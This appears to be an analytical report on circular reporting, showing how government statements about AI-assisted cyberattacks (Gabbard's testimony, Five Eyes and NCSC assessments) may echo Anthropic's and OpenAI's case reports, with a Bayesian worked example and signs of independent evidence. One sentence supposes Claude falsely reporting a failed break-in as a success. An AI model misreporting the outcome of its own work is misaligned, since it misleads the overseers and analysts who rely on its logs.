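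A victim's report to a national agency can repeat what an AI provider told the victim. For example, Anthropic might warn a hospital that someone used Claude to break into its network, and the hospital might then report this to its national agency. The hospital's server records are separate evidence of the break-in, but the claim that Claude was involved still comes from Anthropic.

Companies also report on each other's models. Amazon's threat intelligence report reportedly led to the US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

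The formal sharing schemes mostly deal with software flaws. According to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, the US government set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the vulnerabilities that AI finds. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which CISA runs with the Treasury and the Department of War. Its staff check reported flaws, remove duplicates and pass the rest to the people who can fix them.

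Removing duplicates matters because several companies' models may find the same flaw. Case reports also need duplicates removed, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both caught the same attacker. However, Gold Eagle covers flaws, not misuse.

CISA takes part in Gold Eagle, but it may not receive everything that companies tell the rest of the government. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the White House had left the agency out of its new AI group. Experts told him that this could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators.

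Government testers get a different kind of information by using the models themselves. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so US intelligence agencies may know much more about these models than CAISI publishes.

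The testers produce their own results but depend on the companies for access. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the testing of companies' internal models as voluntary and uneven.

Officials also read what the companies publish. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued advice on advanced models on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and later described the advice as following that announcement (ASD, 2026). Two days is hardly enough time to investigate a model independently.

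Published findings can also reach officials through another organization's report. Verizon's annual study of data breaches is a standard reference on how attackers get into systems. Its 2026 edition included some results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). An analyst who cited both Verizon and Anthropic for one of those results would be counting the same evidence twice.

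### How government information reaches providers

US agencies can already give AI companies intelligence about cyber threats, according to *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some of this intelligence is too sensitive to share, because sharing it could reveal how the government obtained it.

Several writers think the existing arrangements for sharing information are too weak. Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry lack a permanent, two-way classified channel. She was mainly concerned with biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and thought the structures for sharing information about cyber attacks were more developed, at least for unclassified material. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told US agencies to build partnerships with companies to share threat intelligence,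 but Hersman considered its approach still too ad hoc. IAPS proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence build dedicated channels to industry.

Public examples of a government tip leading a provider to an attacker are hard to find. OpenAI (2025) found a group of accounts potentially linked to North Korea after a tip from "a trusted industry partner", a phrase that suggests a company. It also relied on "a credible source" to link some of the accounts to a particular hacking group. That source could have been a government, a security company or an individual researcher.

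A secret tip could make a provider's report look more independent than it is. For example, an intelligence agency might privately tell a provider that a certain email address belongs to Chinese spies. The provider would then find an account registered to that address, see its owner using a model to attack companies, and publish a report blaming China, which the agency would publicly endorse. The report would contain new evidence about the use of AI, but the attribution to China would have come from the agency, so the agency's endorsement would not independently confirm it.

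Nothing public indicates that this happened with GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China. But Anthropic did not explain its attribution, so we can't rule it out. If a government later blames China too, its statement might not be independent confirmation.

### What agencies can know without the providers

Agencies could hold four main kinds of evidence that do not come from a provider's account of a case:

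| Evidence | What it could establish | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | Who the attackers are, whom they work for and how they describe their use of AI | Almost nothing about the cases in Anthropic's reports |
| Victims' forensic records | How the attackers got in, what they ran and what they took | Some technical traces, as in the FBI's alerts about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool |
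| Incident reports | How many organisations report attacks, and of what kind | Yearly totals, which don't separate attacks that used AI |
| Government model tests | What a model can do under set conditions | Detailed results from the UK's AI Security Institute and a total from CAISI |

Evidence about models is therefore the easiest to see, but it can't confirm that a particular attack happened. Signals intelligence could do the most to settle the disputed parts of GTG-1002, but it is also the evidence agencies are least likely to publish.

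Victims' records are a more realistic source of public confirmation. They could show, for example, whether an intruder tried hundreds of passwords faster than a person could. But they would rarely show which model was involved, so they would support Anthropic's account of the intrusion better than its account of Claude's role.

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies claimed in June 2026 that attackers already use AI. They may have had all four kinds of evidence for this claim, or they may have been thinking of Anthropic's reports.

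### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when one report reaches people through several channels and they mistake it for several independent reports. This can happen just because people leave out where they got their information, even if nobody lies.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, a foreign intelligence service, widely identified as Italy's, told the US that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In November 2002 a French official told US diplomats that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium there, which looked like confirmation from a second country. According to the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, US officials learned in March 2003 that the French had based their assessment on the same documents that the US had given to nuclear inspectors. The inspectors found that the documents were forgeries.

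Britain had made a similar claim about Iraq and uranium from Africa. Lord Butler's official review, also in 2004, accepted that the British claim was based on other intelligence, not the forged documents. So two allied governments had made much the same claim as the US, one from the same documents and one from separate sources. The public could not have told from the wording which government had used which evidence.

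Gabbard's testimony to Congress in March 2026 matches a provider's wording more closely than any other government statement does. Her list of victims matches the one in Anthropic's report on GTG-2002, and smaller details also suggest that the report was her source. Anthropic had written that a criminal used Claude Code to "conduct a scaled data extortion operation across multiple international targets", which may explain her odd phrase "international government". She also dated the operation to August 2025, the month of Anthropic's report, although Anthropic had dated the attacks only to "the last month", which could include part of July.

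The written threat assessment that Gabbard was presenting did not include the extortion example in its sections on AI and cyber threats. In that document, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) marked another attack as unconfirmed by writing that a group linked to Iran "claimed" to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. Similar wording in Gabbard's testimony, such as "an AI company reported", would have shown Congress where the extortion example came from.

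The GTG-2002 case was most likely taken from Anthropic's public report to give the testimony a concrete example, though someone may have checked it first. Anthropic and US intelligence are therefore probably not two independent sources for the case.

A shared phrase is much weaker evidence of copying when the phrase is common. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime", and the Five Eyes agency heads wrote ten months later that it "lowers barriers for malicious actors". But a senior US intelligence official, discussing uses such as election interference, had already told Congress in 2024 that generative AI would "lower the barrier for actors", according to Defense One's later report on Gabbard's testimony. The phrase was in use in government well before Anthropic used it, so the company could as easily have borrowed it from officials.

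Agencies sometimes disclose a company's involvement. In guidance on using AI to find and fix software flaws, ASD warned that lower costs and skill barriers also help opportunistic attackers. It thanked Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies, presumably for their help with the document. Readers can therefore see that the guidance is not an independent source for the providers' claims about unskilled attackers.

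### How much an endorsement should change our minds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly repetition weakens an endorsement. Suppose we start out thinking that a reported case is equally likely to be true or false, so the odds are 1:1. The provider then publishes a detailed report, which we think is four times as likely to appear if the case is true as if it is false. The odds become 4:1, and the probability that the case is true is:

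4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

Then an agency endorses the case. If it has its own evidence, it endorses a true case with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.1. If it merely repeats the provider, it endorses the case whether or not it is true. We don't know which it has done, so we call the probability of mere repetition *r*. The agency's statement multiplies the odds by:

[*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*)] ÷ [*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*)]

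The top line is the chance of an endorsement if the case is true, and the bottom line is the chance if it is false.

| Chance of mere repetition (*r*) | Multiplier | New odds | Probability that the case is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6 | 24:1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.45 | 5.8:1 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.05 | 4.2:1 | 81% |

An agency's endorsement raises the probability by 16 percentage points if the agency always uses its own evidence. If there is an even chance (*r* = 0.5) that it is only repeating the provider, the gain falls to about five points, because an agency that repeats the provider also endorses its false cases. The chance that it endorses a false case rises from 10% to 55%.

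Adding agencies helps only if they have done separate work. If six agencies each endorsed the case from independent evidence, the odds would be multiplied by 6 six times, to more than 180,000:1. If one agency checked the case and the other five trusted it, the odds would stay at 24:1. The Five Eyes agencies share so much information that the odds are likely to be much closer to 24:1.

By the same method, and with the numbers above, an agency's silence would lower the probability from 80% to 64%, because the agency would have endorsed most true cases. But agencies rarely confirm espionage in public. If an agency endorsed only 5% of true cases and 1% of false ones, its silence would lower the probability only to about 79%. These numbers seem closer to the GTG-1002 case, so the lack of official confirmation should hardly lower our confidence in Anthropic's account.

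### Whether agreement carries weight

The best argument for trusting an official endorsement is that agencies can check a claim in ways outsiders can't. They may be able to read the attackers' messages, question the victims or ask the provider for its logs. They also have a reputation to protect. After the intelligence failures over Iraq, officials have good reason to avoid giving Congress a false example, especially one that a company could later have to correct.

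Agencies also don't endorse everything. In December 2026, the NCSC confirmed one AI discovery about encryption and played down another. Agreement from an agency is more informative if that agency sometimes disagrees in public.

An agency can also add something even if it has only the provider's evidence, by catching mistakes in how the provider interpreted it. Government analysts who examined Anthropic's logs, for example, might find that the company had overestimated Claude's share of the work. But if the logs recorded a break-in that Claude had falsely reported as a success, the analysts would be misled too.

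The counterargument is that being able to check a claim doesn't show that anyone did. Gabbard used GTG-2002 as a single example in a long statement about threats to the US, and her main point, that AI would probably speed up attacks, didn't depend on it, so staff may not have thought the example worth investigating.

The risk to an agency's reputation may also be small. She named no victim, attacker or company, so anyone outside government would find it very hard to prove her wrong. Anthropic would receive most of the criticism if it withdrew the case.

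Agencies also have a reason to avoid public arguments with providers, because they depend on them for tips and access to models. This reason has limits, since the US government was willing to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it is still easier for an agency to leave a doubtful claim alone than to dispute it.

How much weight an official's agreement with Anthropic deserves depends on the claim. The NCSC agrees that attackers mostly use AI to speed up old methods. It has handled hundreds of incidents, so this view probably draws a good deal on what it has seen and deserves weight. Gabbard's reference to GTG-2002 deserves much less, because everything she said about it could have come from Anthropic's report.

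### Signs that a statement is independent

Readers usually can't find out how an agency checked a claim, but they can look for traces of separate work in what it publishes.

The most obvious sign that an agency has its own evidence is that it reports new facts. An agency that has investigated a case will usually know something the provider did not publish, such as how the attackers got in or what they did after the provider banned them. But the new facts have to be correct, because a mistake in retelling can look like new information. Defense One, for example, mistakenly labelled the extortion campaign "China-run".

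An agency's own list of indicators of compromise is better evidence that it investigated independently, because other people can test the indicators. A list identical to the provider's might be a copy, so the ideal list overlaps only partly. A few shared addresses or files suggest that the agency and the provider are describing the same attacker, and additional ones suggest that the agency found its own evidence.

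A single trace can be valuable if it connects the provider's logs to outside evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. The email address used to register at least one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Recipients could therefore have evidence in their own inboxes, independent of OpenAI's records.

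A victim's confirmation helps most when the victim explains how it knows. "Our records show that someone copied the customer database on 3 August" is separate evidence, but "Anthropic told us that an AI-enabled attacker had copied our database" only repeats Anthropic's account.

Agencies can also state their sources, as the FBI did with the numbered references in its ARTEX alert. Readers can then often see that a claim is not independent and avoid counting the same evidence twice.

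The last sign that an agency reached its own view is a detail that disagrees with the provider, since an agency that is only copying has little reason to change anything. The NCSC, for example, holds that agentic hacking frameworks give typical attackers "no new capability". It rates the tools noticeably lower than Anthropic does, which suggests that its analysts assessed them independently.

Microsoft is a company and not a government agency, but its report on the Russian hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006 is a useful standard for comparison:

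| Sign | Gabbard on GTG-2002 | Microsoft on GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | None | How the hackers' control panel and malware worked |
| Separate indicators | None | Web domains, internet addresses and file fingerprints |
| Victim confirmation | None | No named victim, but evidence from infected computers |
| Stated source | None | Thanks to Anthropic and OpenAI for their help |
| Dissenting detail | None | A more modest description of AI's role |

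An agency could state in one sentence whether it had seen evidence other than the provider's. Readers could then tell whether the agency was confirming the provider's account or repeating it. The statement would reveal very little about how the agency got its evidence, and the agency would not have to publish intercepted messages or name victims such as hospitals.
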